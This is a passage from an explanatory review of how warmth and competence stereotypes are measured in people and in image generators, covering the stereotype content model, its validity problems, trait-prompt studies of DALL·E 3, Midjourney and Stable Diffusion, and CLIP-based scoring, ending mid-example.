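Critics and defenders of WEAT agree more than their language suggests. *Semantic Properties* accepts that the test can confirm a bias but objects to using it to measure one. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) notes that WEAT began as an indicator of bias and that researchers later used it as a predictor. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) matched the word lists properly, WEAT predicted bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to, but hardly predicted bias in detecting hate speech.

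On this view, a high score is good evidence of an association, but a low score is weak evidence that there is none. The doctor example supports the claim about low scores for generators. A high score is less reliable evidence for generators, because a high T2IAT or VEAT score can come from CLIP rather than from the images or videos.

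## How well do warmth and competence describe stereotypes?

The best-known results from T2IAT and VEAT concern pleasantness, a single scale from good to bad on which the women in Sora's videos scored higher than the men. A single scale can miss what is harmful about a stereotype, because people can like a group and still consider it incapable. The stereotype content model (SCM) therefore treats warmth and competence as separate dimensions. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) trace both dimensions to what people want to know when they meet a stranger or an unfamiliar group.

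Warmth and competence give a useful but rough summary of what Americans think their society believes about many groups. The questionnaires used to measure them are less sound than the model's popularity suggests, and when people describe groups in their own words, they mention a lot that the two dimensions leave out.

### The surveys behind the model

In the first main study, 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts rated 23 groups on nine traits, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Four traits measured warmth (tolerant, warm, good-natured and sincere) and five measured competence (competent, confident, independent, competitive and intelligent). Each question began "As viewed by society", and the instructions said that the researchers were not interested in personal beliefs. This wording makes it easier to report an unflattering stereotype, but it also means that the scores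 describe what respondents think other people believe, and respondents could be wrong about that.

Fiske and colleagues averaged the ratings for each group and ran a cluster analysis, which puts together groups with similar pairs of scores. In a second study, 148 students rated a new list of groups, this time including some they belonged to. Another 55 students rated how strongly each group made their own group feel various emotions. The table shows the averages for the five clusters.

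| Groups in the cluster | Competence | Warmth | Admiration | Envy | Pity | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians, middle-class people, students, white people, women | 3.78 | 3.79 | 2.72 | 1.57 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Asians, educated people, Jews, men, professionals, rich people | 4.29 | 3.23 | 2.82 | 2.58 | 1.37 | 1.76 |
| Disabled people, elderly people, people with intellectual disabilities | 2.28 | 3.73 | 2.29 | 1.03 | 3.66 | 1.70 |
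| Homeless people, poor people, welfare recipients | 1.97 | 2.42 | 1.36 | 1.03 | 3.39 | 2.50 |
| Black people, blue-collar workers, gay men, Hispanics, Muslims, Native Americans, young people | 3.16 | 3.14 | 2.06 | 1.26 | 1.96 | 1.82 |

The model predicts admiration for groups seen as warm and competent, envy for those seen as competent but cold, pity for those seen as warm but incompetent, and contempt for those seen as cold and incompetent. Envy, pity and contempt were each strongest toward the predicted cluster of groups, although homeless and poor people drew more pity than contempt. The emotion results come from only 55 students, 50 of whom were women.

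The model's most distinctive claim is that many stereotypes are mixed, meaning high on one dimension and low on the other. By the studies' criteria, this was true of about half the groups in the first and a third in the second. But some of the "low" ratings are not very low. The "cold" groups in the second row scored 3.23 for warmth, above the middle of the scale and slightly above the nondescript groups in the last row. They are cold only compared with their own competence scores or with the warmest groups.

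The four labels are also less stable than the scores. In five further samples from around the United States, Black professionals averaged 3.83 for competence and 3.37 for warmth, and Fiske and colleagues placed them with the competent but cold groups. In a later chart from a representative American sample, reproduced in W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Stereotype Content Model*, their scores are nearly the same, at about 3.8 and 3.5, but they appear with the warm and competent groups. The label depends on which other groups are in the survey and where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups.

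Ratings of a broad group can also hide opposite stereotypes of its subgroups. Women as a whole scored well on both dimensions, but the students in the first study rated housewives 1.48 points higher on warmth than on competence, and businesswomen 0.90 points higher on competence than on warmth. Black people overall scored in the middle on both dimensions, while poor Black people scored low on both. An evaluator who uses such a survey's ratings of women has to decide which women the generator's prompt refers to.

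### Status, competition and behaviour

According to the SCM, people infer that high-status groups are competent and that groups they compete with are cold. The evidence for the link between status and competence looks very strong. Average ratings of the two correlated at .97 or .98 across the groups in the first two studies.

Such a high correlation could also mean that the two scales measure nearly the same thing. Fiske and colleagues reply that having a prestigious job is conceptually different from being capable, and that respondents could have seen high-status groups as undeserving. They also removed a question about education that overlapped with intelligence, and the correlation stayed at .98. Their reply is reasonable in theory, but nobody could tell from these data whether a group's score reflects perceived ability or perceived success. An experiment described by W. W. Norton is better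 evidence of cause. People who read about a fictitious immigrant group rated it as competent if its members had been economically successful at home, and as warm if they came from a country known for cooperative citizens.

Competition is a weaker predictor. Its correlation with warmth ranged from −.53 to −.69 across group averages, but only from −.11 to −.36 within individual respondents' answers. Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt (2015) revised this part of the model in *Forecasting the Primary Dimension of Social Perception*. They found that warmth depends on symbolic threat (to a society's values) as well as realistic threat (to its resources), so a group can seem cold without competing for jobs.

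The BIAS map, a 2007 extension of the SCM, links the four combinations of warmth and competence to behaviour as well as emotion. Ostrow and Lopez (2025) explain in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* that groups people see as cold and incompetent are more often targets of both active harm, such as harassment, and passive harm, such as neglect. Evaluators like the SCM partly because this link seems to connect a stereotyped picture with real mistreatment. But Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2020), in *Groups' warmth is a personal matter*, list the 2007 study as evidence about behavioural intentions, which is weaker than evidence about what people do.

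### What carries over to other countries

The title of a well-known review by Cuddy, Fiske and Glick describes warmth and competence as "universal dimensions". The main support for this claim comes from a 2009 study in which Cuddy, Fiske and colleagues surveyed 1,028 people in seven European and three East Asian countries. The two dimensions again distinguished groups, many groups had mixed stereotypes, and status and competition predicted the ratings much as in the United States. Unlike Americans, however, respondents in the more collectivist countries did not place their own groups in the warm and competent cluster.

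The general pattern replicates, but a particular group's position can change depending on who is asked. In the charts that W. W. Norton reproduces, Americans see the Irish as warm and competent, while other Europeans see them as warm but less competent. People in more unequal societies are especially likely to see poorer people as incompetent. A benchmark made from American ratings is therefore a poor standard for judging pictures of the same groups elsewhere.

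### Whether the scales work equally well for every group

These comparisons assume that the questions measure the same thing for every group. We can write a respondent's rating of a group on one trait as

rating = intercept + loading × warmth + error

The loading is how strongly the trait reflects warmth, and the intercept is the rating's starting point. Measurement invariance means that these values do not change between groups or countries. Researchers test it in steps:

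- **Configural invariance**: the same traits belong to the same dimension for each group.
- **Metric invariance**: the loadings are also equal, so a one-point rise in warmth has the same effect on each rating. Researchers need this to compare correlations between groups.
- **Scalar invariance**: the intercepts are equal too, so two equally warm groups get the same expected ratings. Researchers need this to compare averages.

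A failure at the last step can make two groups appear to differ when they do not. If people see both groups as equally warm, each has a true score of 3. But suppose that for one group, respondents take "tolerant" to be about religious views and rate it 0.6 points lower. On a four-trait scale, that group's average falls to 2.85, so it looks colder than the other. If the loadings differ, a real change in warmth will look larger for one group than for another.

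A Web of Science search for the SCM returns about 900 results, but Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*, found only nine published studies that had tested its two-dimensional structure with confirmatory factor analysis. This method checks whether ratings follow a pattern specified in advance. In a preregistered study, they applied it to existing data from 31,673 people. They first tested whether the ratings of each group (or, in some studies, each person) fitted one warmth and one competence factor, and then tested invariance among those that did.

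| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 78 | 29 |
| Groups or people rated | 586 | 507 |
| Ratings fitted the two dimensions | 204 (35%) | 178 (35%) |
| Averages were comparable with at least one other group's | 67 (11%) | 58 (11%) |
| Datasets with at least two comparable averages | 21 (27%) | 14 (48%) |
| Datasets that passed in full for every group | 3 | 2 |

These results are poor even though Friehs and colleagues used a lenient criterion for comparing averages. They let some traits behave differently between groups, as long as at least two per dimension behaved the same. The scales' average reliability was good (.81 to .85), so a researcher who checked only reliability would have noticed nothing wrong. Ratings can be consistent because respondents' generally good or bad impression of a group affects how they rate it on every trait.

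Some of the published differences may still be real despite the failures. Small samples can make a model fit badly, and some of the samples were small. The tests also examine how ratings of one group vary between respondents, whereas the SCM is mainly about how average ratings vary between groups. Friehs and colleagues call the theory well founded and attribute the failures to the scales.

The size of a difference also matters. In the second study by Fiske and colleagues, disabled and elderly people scored 1.31 points higher than homeless and poor people on a warmth scale that averages six traits. One trait could not produce that gap alone, because its ratings would have to differ by almost 8 points, and ratings only run from 1 to 5. Gaps that large are probably real, but one ambiguous adjective could easily produce a gap of 0.15.

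Using better-validated traits may not change the broad picture much either. Ostrow and Lopez surveyed 97 people about seven gender and sexuality groups, and the respondents rated women as warmest and men as most competent. The overall pattern hardly changed when they repeated the analysis using only the traits that a later validation study supported.

In *Comparing Social Perceptions of Culturally Emic Protagonists Using the Stereotype Content Model*, Schemmerling, Friehs and colleagues (2023) compared how 2,901 people in eight countries and four languages rated their head of state, physicians and protesters against COVID-19 measures. Warmth had a comparable meaning across all eight countries, and average warmth ratings could be compared for heads of state and protesters, but not for physicians. But competence failed the first, configural step in 25 of 57 analyses (44%), so the researchers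 could not test whether it meant the same thing.

When Schemmerling and colleagues compared Portugal with Brazil, warmth failed the first step for two of the three targets, even though the countries share a language. They are unsure how much of the trouble with competence is technical. The traits they had to drop mostly concerned assertiveness, which may not belong on the same scale as ability. Their targets are also unusual, since heads of state differ between countries in ways that "elderly people" probably do not. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust international rankings of competence.

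### The ABC model

The surveys also let respondents rate groups only on the dimensions that the researchers had chosen. If people mainly think about groups in some other way, these surveys could not have revealed it, even with better traits for measuring warmth and competence.

Koch and colleagues describe a 2016 project that avoided this problem. The researchers asked people to name groups in society and then asked others how similar the groups were, without saying in what respect. Someone might call doctors and bankers similar because both are well paid, or different because doctors seem kinder. The researchers used the average similarities to draw a map with similar groups close together. They then asked new participants to rate the groups on more than 20 scales and looked for directions across the map in which these ratings rose steadily.

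Two dimensions matched the map almost perfectly. One was agency, which combines power, status, wealth and assertiveness. The other was beliefs, which range from traditional and religious to modern and liberal. Communion, the model's name for warmth, did not have its own direction on the map, because people saw groups near the centre as warm and groups at the extremes as cold. In the agency, beliefs and communion (ABC) model, warmth was therefore a by-product of being average, whereas in the SCM it is the first thing people judge. The similarity ratings came from more than 4,000 people, so a small sample does not explain the disagreement.

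Supporters of the two models then worked together on the 2020 paper. They suspected that averaging had hidden differences in warmth. If half the respondents see conservatives as warm (5) and liberals as cold (1), and the other half see the reverse, both groups average 3, so the average map shows no difference even though every respondent sees a large one.

The data supported this explanation. In samples from the United States, Germany, India and South Africa, people agreed less about groups' warmth than about their agency and beliefs. People tended to see groups as warm when the groups resembled them in status and beliefs. When the researchers analysed individual answers instead of averages, all three dimensions helped explain the similarity ratings. The SCM's supporters accepted that people spontaneously use beliefs, and the ABC model's supporters accepted the same about warmth, at least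 when judging similarity.

In 2021, Abele and others, including members of both camps, proposed a common framework. Schemmerling and colleagues summarise it as having a horizontal dimension, about getting along with others, and a vertical dimension, about rising in the hierarchy. Warmth and communion belong to the horizontal dimension, and competence and agency to the vertical. The framework makes results from the two models easier to compare, but researchers still debate how many dimensions there are and which matters most.

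The finding about consensus is a serious problem for bias metrics. If a stereotype is a *shared* belief, an average warmth score may not describe a stereotype. An evaluator who says a generator makes a group look "stereotypically cold" should be able to say who sees the group as cold.

### Parts of warmth and competence

Each dimension also combines traits that don't always occur together. Warmth includes sociability (being friendly) and morality (being honest and trustworthy), but a charming fraudster is sociable without being moral. Competence includes ability and assertiveness, and a shy expert has more ability than assertiveness. People do not always view high assertiveness favorably and may call it aggression.

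Friehs and colleagues cite a 2015 study that tested two models on ratings of 25 groups. The model with only warmth and competence fitted one group, while the model that split these into four narrower dimensions fitted 13. This supports the finer division, although it still failed for almost half the groups. Schemmerling and colleagues point to 2022 research in which the parts of each dimension correlated so strongly that they were hard to separate. A questionnaire may therefore not be able to measure all four parts separately, even though the division is clear in theory.

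People also think of groups in terms that fit neither dimension. In research from 2022 on the spontaneous stereotype content model, participants described groups in their own words, and about 14 kinds of content covered 80–95% of the answers. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, report how common each kind was:

| Content | Share of people's answers |
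|---|---|
| Ability | 18% |
| Morality | 16% |
| Sociability | 16% |
| Assertiveness | 14% |
| Status | 9% |
| Appearance | 8% |
| Emotion | 8% |
| Beliefs | 7% |
| Deviance (being unusual) | 4% |
| Health | 3% |

The remaining kinds of content, such as occupation and geography, each accounted for about 2% or less of the answers. The percentages add up to more than 100%, presumably because one answer can count towards several kinds. The first four rows make up warmth and competence, so the two together cover at most 63% of the answers. Nicolas and Caliskan found a similar pattern in three language models, including GPT-3.5. Warmth and competence covered 54–63% of the characteristics the models listed, while the full set of kinds covered 88–94%.

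Warmth and competence are the most common content of stereotypes, as the SCM holds, but the model leaves out a lot, including some content that is especially relevant to pictures. When Ostrow and Lopez asked people for words that society associates with lesbians, the most frequent included "masculine", "manly" and "butch". A generator could follow that stereotype closely in clothing and hair without changing how warm or competent the women looked.

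### Direction and representativeness

Two groups can have the same warmth and competence scores and still face different stereotypes. In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (2024), Nicolas and Caliskan distinguish the direction of a stereotype from its representativeness. Direction is which end of a dimension people associate with a group, such as friendly or unfriendly. Representativeness is how much of the stereotype is about that dimension.

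Americans rate both nurses and doctors as warm and competent, so the two stereotypes have similar directions. But in their own words, they describe nurses mostly in terms of warmth and doctors mostly in terms of competence. Suppose people call nurses "kind, caring, gentle, patient, skilled" and doctors "clever, skilled, educated, confident, kind". All the words are positive, so both groups score high on both dimensions, but four of the five words for nurses describe warmth, compared with only one of the five for doctors.

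Nicolas and Caliskan tested whether direction and representativeness are distinct in GPT-3.5 and in SBERT, a text-embedding model. They coded the words that each model associated with a wide range of social groups. Direction explained only 3–6% of the variation in representativeness. For example, GPT-3.5's associations with Christians and Hindus had almost the same direction on warmth (d = 0.08), but warmth was far more representative of Christians than of Hindus (d = 3.38). A metric based on direction alone would not detect this difference.

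Some examples are less clear. For men and women, the paper treats the directions on warmth as similar because the difference was not significant (p = 0.056), even though the effect size was d = 1.00. The difference in representativeness was only somewhat larger (d = 1.40). The separation was also weaker when the researchers used surnames instead of group labels, and direction then explained at most 37% of the variation.

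Noise could explain some of the separation between representativeness and direction, just as it could explain some of the IAT's weak correlation with self-report. But it would not explain why representativeness helped to predict how positively GPT-3.5 rated a group overall. The model tended to rate a group more positively if it associated the group with higher competence, but only when competence was a large part of its associations with that group; otherwise, the direction made no significant difference. The earlier research with people found the same pattern, so the evidence for the distinction does not come only from two language models that newer ones have since replaced.

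### Reducing stereotypes to two numbers

Warmth and competence scores are most useful for suggesting hypotheses about large differences. The surveys give an evaluator good reason to check whether a generator makes elderly people look kind but helpless, because that stereotype is strong and has appeared in several samples. They give much less reason to rank 20 groups by warmth and treat every step in the ranking as meaningful. A generator's output could also differ from the survey scores because the scores are wrong.

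Competence is hard to interpret because the theories define its relation to status differently. The SCM treats status as a cause of perceived competence, the ABC model makes it part of agency, and the spontaneous model counts it separately. An expensive suit could therefore raise a portrait's "competence" score for reasons that are valid under only some of these theories. An evaluator could reduce the ambiguity by scoring ability, assertiveness and status separately, if viewers can tell them apart.

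For warmth, the evaluator should report how much raters disagree and, where possible, how their answers vary with their own status and beliefs. An average of 3 could mean that everyone finds a portrait neutral, or that half find it friendly and half find it threatening, in which case the portrait might also divide its viewers.

Equal scores are also weak evidence that a developer has removed a stereotype. Nicolas and Caliskan describe research in which Americans rated Black and Asian people as similarly neutral on both warmth and competence. When they described the groups in their own words, however, they mentioned warmth more often for Black people and competence more often for Asian people. A generator could reproduce this pattern by mostly drawing Black people with friends and Asian people at work. If everyone in the pictures looked equally friendly and capable, the average warmth and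 competence scores would be the same for both groups.

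## Who appears when a generator is asked for a warm or competent person?

The simplest way to look for warmth and competence stereotypes in a generator is to put the trait in the prompt. An evaluator requests many pictures of "a competent person" without naming a group, and people record the apparent gender, age or skin colour of whoever appears. The method needs no embeddings and no ratings of how competent a face looks. Evaluators have found large effects this way, but the size and even the direction of the effects depend on what the results are compared with.

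### Reversing the survey question

Trait prompts reverse the usual survey method by starting with a trait and showing which group it evokes. Otterbacher, Bates and Clough (2017), in *Competent Men and Warm Women*, tested this reversed method on the search engine Bing. They adapted a 1930s method in which people picked the traits from a list that best described an ethnic group. For "person" and for 68 queries such as "intelligent person", they requested 1,000 images in each of four countries. "Person" returned more photographs of men than of women. Queries with warm traits such as "emotional" returned women more often, while those with traits such as "rational" returned men more often.

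Starting from the groups and starting from the trait can give opposite answers. Suppose a collection has captioned pictures of 800 men and 200 women, and the captions describe 80 of the men (10%) and 40 of the women (20%) as competent. Women are described as competent at twice the rate of men, but a search for "competent" will return 120 pictures, two thirds of them showing men, because the collection has four times as many men as women.

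A neutral prompt can separate these two effects. In this example, "person" would return 80% men, so adding "competent" *lowers* the share of men to 67%. The odds (men divided by women) fall from 4 to 2, a ratio of 0.5, which is the same as 10% divided by 20%. In this idealised case, comparing the trait prompt with a neutral prompt recovers the answer to the survey question, which is a good argument for using the generator's own baseline as the norm.

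Real generators do not sample from captions this neatly. Fraser and colleagues point out that caption writers often leave out what they take for granted. If they mention a woman's competence because it surprises them but rarely mention a man's, a generator could associate men with competence less strongly than people do, or even associate competence more with women.

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They argue that no generator can picture a trait that has no visible counterpart without making dangerous assumptions. If they are right, no mix of faces is the correct response to "a competent person". Even then, evaluators can use trait prompts, because they can measure whether a word changes who appears without knowing who should appear.

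### Sixteen pairs of traits

The early study by Fraser and colleagues tested DALL-E 2, Midjourney 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, using pictures from October 2022. It used 16 pairs of opposite traits, such as "powerless" and "powerful", from the ABC model of agency, beliefs and communion. Each generator produced 408 portraits, 12 for each of the 32 traits and 24 of "a person". The three researchers coded every portrait and averaged their codes. They agreed less on age (a kappa of 0.54 to 0.76) than on gender, but mostly more than on skin colour.

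The prompts used "friendly" and "unfriendly" in place of "warm" and "cold", two of the stereotype content model's most important words. "Warm" and "cold" were too ambiguous, and a prompt for a cold person could produce someone who was physically freezing.

Fraser and colleagues used survey research to predict who would appear for each dimension. The table shows whether the difference between opposite traits was significant and in the predicted direction.

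| Prediction | Midjourney | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agency: more men | Held | No difference | No difference |
| High agency: lighter skin | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| High agency: older | Held | Reversed | No difference |
| Progressive beliefs: lighter skin | Held | No difference | Held |
| Progressive beliefs: younger | No difference | Held | Held |
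| High communion: more women | Held | No difference | Held |
| High communion: lighter skin | No difference | Reversed | Reversed |
| High communion: older | Reversed | Reversed | No difference |

Eight of the 24 predictions held, and five results were significant in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce only one or two significant results, so the traits clearly affect who appears. But the generators' associations sometimes contradict the stereotypes found in surveys. For instance, survey respondents see older people as higher in communion than younger people, yet all three generators strongly linked "likable" with youth.

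The results for whole dimensions also depend on very few words. The link between progressive beliefs and lighter skin came mainly from "science-oriented" and "modern", so it may not apply to "liberal". Some words changed the whole scene. "Competitive" typically produced athletes, and "traditional" produced women in the traditional dress of various cultures. The most consistent result was that all three generators tended to draw men with darker skin for the single word "poor".

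Stable Diffusion's portraits of "a person" were mostly of women, but its portraits for traits at both ends of the dimensions were mostly of men. Testing opposite traits was therefore a valuable control. An evaluator who compared only one trait with the neutral prompt could conclude that men appeared because of that particular trait, when the opposite trait also produced mostly men.

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, had crowd workers code 50 DALL-E 2 pictures for each of a longer list of traits. "Intelligent" and "rational" produced only men, while "warm", "sensitive" and "affectionate" produced at least as many women as men. The SCM could explain this difference, but "gullible", "self-critical" and "moral" also produced only men, even though gullibility is not a form of competence and morality is part of warmth. Only five traits on the list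 produced at least as many women as men. DALL-E 2 already drew 70% men for "person", and many different adjectives seem to have increased that share.

### A preregistered test of "warm" and "competent"

Weinmann and colleagues ran the most careful test of the two SCM words. They registered their hypotheses in advance. They then generated 1,344 images with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, half in early March 2025 and half four weeks later. Of these, 576 came from prompts for a "person", a "warm person" and a "competent person", 64 per prompt from each generator. One researcher coded the gender of everyone depicted, and a second coded a fifth of the images and agreed in every case.

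| Share of women | "Person" | "Warm person" | "Competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48.4% | 45.3% | 28.1% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 42.2% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.5% | 81.3% | 0% |
| All three | 73.4% | 71.4% | 23.4% |

The prompt "person" produced more women than men, contrary to what Weinmann and colleagues expected. Adding "warm" did not significantly change the share of women, which they had expected to rise. Adding "competent" raised the share of men in all three generators, as they had predicted. With Stable Diffusion, the number of women fell from 56 in 64 pictures to none.

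The share of women fell by 2 points for "warm", with a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had little room for an increase because they already drew more than 80% women for "person". DALL·E 3 had plenty of room and still showed no increase. But Weinmann and colleagues concede that "warm" may have produced people in woolly hats, the same problem that led Fraser and colleagues to drop the word. The result is therefore weak evidence about warmth in the SCM's sense.

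The gender ratio almost reverses between "competent" and "warm", and the full table, which includes the neutral prompt, shows that "competent" accounts for the whole reversal. bidt's *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*, a blog post from the institute that funded the study, accurately reports the reversal but leaves out the neutral prompt, so readers could easily infer that one word produces more men and the other more women.

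### Which generator is most biased?

The choice of norm determines whether Midjourney's result for "competent person" counts as biased, and it changes how the generators rank. The table uses the published counts for this prompt.

| Generator | Distance from equal shares | Fall in women from "person" | Odds ratio for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 22 points | 20 points | 2.4 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 8 points | 42 points | 7.4 |
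| Stable Diffusion XL | 50 points | 88 points | Infinite |

Stable Diffusion is worst on every measure. DALL·E 3 is more biased than Midjourney when the norm is equal shares, but less biased when the norm is the neutral prompt. A company choosing between those two could therefore justify either choice with the same 256 pictures. Midjourney is the better option if the company wants balanced pictures of competent people, while DALL·E 3 is better if it wants the word "competent" to have little effect on the gender of the people shown.

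The last column needs some care. Across all three generators, "person" produced 51 men and 141 women, and "competent person" produced 147 men and 45 women. The odds ratio is

(147/45) / (51/141) = 3.27 / 0.36 ≈ 9.03

When the prompt included "competent", the share of men rose from 26.6% to 76.6%, so a man was about 2.9 times as likely to appear. Weinmann and colleagues mistakenly write that a man was 9.03 times more likely to appear, but 9.03 is the ratio of the odds, not of the probabilities.

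The combined figure of 9.03 doesn't describe any of the three generators well either, because it averages over one with a moderate effect, one with a large effect, and Stable Diffusion, which drew no women. That zero also prevented Weinmann and colleagues from fitting the regression they had planned to use to compare the generators. The plain shares are more informative for most readers.

### How neutral is a neutral prompt?

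Comparing with a baseline works only if the baseline is reasonably stable, and in newer generators it may not be. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 400 pictures for each of four neutral phrases with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, and used software to classify gender. Gemini produced at least 86% women for every phrase. GPT Image produced these shares of men:

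| Neutral prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% |
| "a person" | 63.7% |
| "someone" | 27.5% |

Suppose GPT Image drew 80% men for "a competent person". An evaluator would report that "competent" shifts the images toward men if the baseline were "a person" or "someone", but toward women if it were "a human being" or "an individual". Averaging over several neutral phrases would make the result less arbitrary, but it would still depend on which phrases were chosen.

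The rest of the prompt matters too. Weinmann and colleagues began every prompt with "color portrait photograph of a", and they suggest that colourful portraits may be associated with women. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) offers some support for this. In its tests of Stable Diffusion 3.5, adding the word "beautiful" to portrait prompts reduced the number of men from 99 in 100 to 50 for hospital directors, and from 79 to 21 for paramedics. The opening phrase could therefore explain why so many women appeared for "person", but it cannot by itself explain the drop for "competent person", because both prompts contained it.

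Weinmann and colleagues also suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias produced the surplus of women, citing OpenAI's published measures, but OpenAI's generator was the only one of the three without a surplus. Fraser and colleagues offer an explanation that fits better: the makers of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion optimised them for attractive pictures, and Western art has long favoured young women as subjects. Both generators already tended to show women for "a person" in 2022. If "person" mostly produces attractive portraits and "competent person" office portraits, some of the shift between the two prompts would reflect a change of genre. Fraser and colleagues also tested opposite traits, and adding an "incompetent person" prompt in the same way would help to show how much of the shift is specific to competence.

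An evaluator can avoid the baseline problem by measuring only the distance from equal shares. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, did this for 20 adjectives in nine languages. If P(x) is the share of one gender for prompt x, their score is the mean absolute deviation:

MAD = mean of |P(x) − 0.5|

They found less gender bias for adjectives than for occupations. However, taking the absolute value discards the direction of the bias. A generator that draws 80% women for "warm" and 80% men for "ambitious" has a MAD of 0.30, and so does one that does the opposite, although only the first follows the stereotype.

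Results in English may not carry over to other languages. *Beyond Content* (2025) tested personal-trait words with a fixed grammatical gender. For words that are masculine in French, the generator Flux drew men in 20% of its pictures from English prompts and 87% of those from French prompts.

### Framing, smiles and tilted heads

Weinmann and colleagues measured the 768 portraits from the prompts "man" and "woman" on three features that earlier research had linked to dominance or subordination.

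**Facial prominence** is how much of the picture the face fills. Research from 1983 onwards found that pictures of men tend to show more face and less body, and that people can look more competent when their faces are more prominent. The original measure divides the height of the face by the height of the visible body. Weinmann and colleagues instead divided the area of the face by the area of the whole picture, and the two measures correlated at .87 in a check of 30 images. Men's faces filled 13% of the picture on average and women's 10% (d = 0.66).

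**Head tilt** is the sideways angle of the head. Women averaged 7.7 degrees and men 5.6 (d = 0.35). DALL·E 3 had by far the largest gap, Stable Diffusion had a small one, and Midjourney had no significant gap.

**Smiling** caused the most trouble. The plan was to count how many men and women smiled, but the counts hardly varied within each generator:

| Generator | Faces that smiled |
|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 100% |
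| Stable Diffusion XL | 97.3% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 0.8% |

Weinmann and colleagues therefore switched to measuring smile strength, using only the smiling faces from DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion. They drew a triangle between the corners of the mouth and the midpoint between the lips, and averaged the two angles at the corners. A flat mouth scores 0 degrees. Women averaged 16.6 degrees and men 14.0. In a mouth 60 pixels wide, the midpoint would be about 9 pixels below the corners for women and 7.5 for men.

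The paper concludes that the data support its hypothesis that women would smile more often, but the two generators produced 258 smiling women and 249 smiling men, which is almost the same number. The difference in smile strength is large, at about 0.8 standard deviations, but the researchers chose this measure after seeing the data. The angle used to measure strength may also change for reasons other than smiling, because an open mouth lowers the midpoint between the lips and a head tipped forward makes any mouth look more curved.

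Much of the variation in all three features reflects each generator's photographic style. The choice of generator explains about 41% of the variation in head tilt, whereas gender explains about 3%. Style can also hide a gender difference. According to Weinmann and colleagues, Stable Diffusion interpreted "portrait" narrowly. It showed no gap in facial prominence, perhaps because tight framing leaves little room for one. Similarly, Midjourney's faces are serious, so a gender difference in smiling can't be measured from them. These null results are weak evidence that the generators portray men and women alike.

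A generator's style can also vary. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) reports that women smiled more than men in occupational pictures from three generators, including an earlier version of Midjourney. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports that about 73% of women smiled in occupational pictures from DALL·E 3 and Ideogram combined. In Ideogram's pictures alone, 74.5% of women and 33.3% of men smiled. More than a quarter of the women in DALL·E 3's occupational pictures were therefore not smiling, although it drew a smile on every face in the portrait study. Evaluators measuring smiling would do better with prompts that produce a mixture of expressions.

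The prompts for men and women differed by only one word, so a generator's overall style cannot explain the gaps between its images of men and women. Those gaps are real differences in presentation, but it is less clear whether they are stereotypes, because they may copy differences in real photographs. The smile measure comes from *A Century of Portraits* (Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues, 2015), which designed it to trace how the custom of smiling for the camera developed in 37,921 American yearbook photographs from 1905 to 2013. Women smiled more than men throughout that period. DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion are biased if the norm is that men and women should look equally cheerful. To judge them against real portraits instead, an evaluator would have to measure the gap in comparable photographs and check whether the generators exaggerate it, which Weinmann and colleagues did not do.

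The gender gaps in facial prominence, smiling and head tilt also did not consistently occur together. DALL·E 3 had all three, Midjourney had only the gap in facial prominence, and Stable Diffusion had only the gaps in smiling and head tilt. Stable Diffusion drew no competent women, yet it gave women's and men's faces equal prominence. If all three features reflected one tendency to show women as subordinate, the gaps should occur together, so it seems safer to report them separately than to combine them into a single score for presentational bias.

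Weinmann and colleagues measured these features only in pictures of "a man" and "a woman", so their results don't show whether the words "warm" or "competent" change a person's expression or pose. No one rated how warm, capable or submissive the portraits looked. The link between a tilted head and low status comes from research on paintings and photographs of people, and viewers may not notice a two-degree difference in tilt.

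## Can software score warmth and competence in a generated picture?

Trait prompts show who appears when someone requests "a competent person", but not whether a particular portrait looks competent. People could rate the portraits, but that would be slow and expensive for a benchmark with over 100,000 pictures. Lichtenberg and colleagues used CLIP to score the pictures in INCLUDE-BENCH, their benchmark of disability stereotypes. Other researchers have a model describe each picture and then score the description. Both methods produce numbers labelled "warmth" and "competence", but researchers need to check that the numbers measure those traits.

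### Projecting a picture onto an axis

The evaluator first chooses phrases for each end of a dimension. For warmth, INCLUDE-BENCH uses words such as "trustworthy" and "friendly" at one end and "cold" and "selfish" at the other. CLIP converts each phrase into an embedding. The evaluator averages the embeddings at each end, subtracts the negative average (w⁻) from the positive one (w⁺), and divides the difference by its length. The result is an axis of length 1 that points from cold to warm:

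δ = (w⁺ − w⁻) / |w⁺ − w⁻|

A picture's warmth score is the sum of the products of matching numbers in its embedding x and the axis:

warmth(x) = x · δ

Here is an invented example with two-number embeddings. Suppose "friendly" is (0.9, 0.5), "trustworthy" is (0.7, 0.7), "cold" is (0.6, 0.1) and "selfish" is (0.4, 0.3). The averages are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.2), so the difference is (0.3, 0.4). Its length is 0.5, which makes the axis (0.6, 0.8). Two portraits with the embeddings (0.80, 0.60) and (0.96, 0.28) then score

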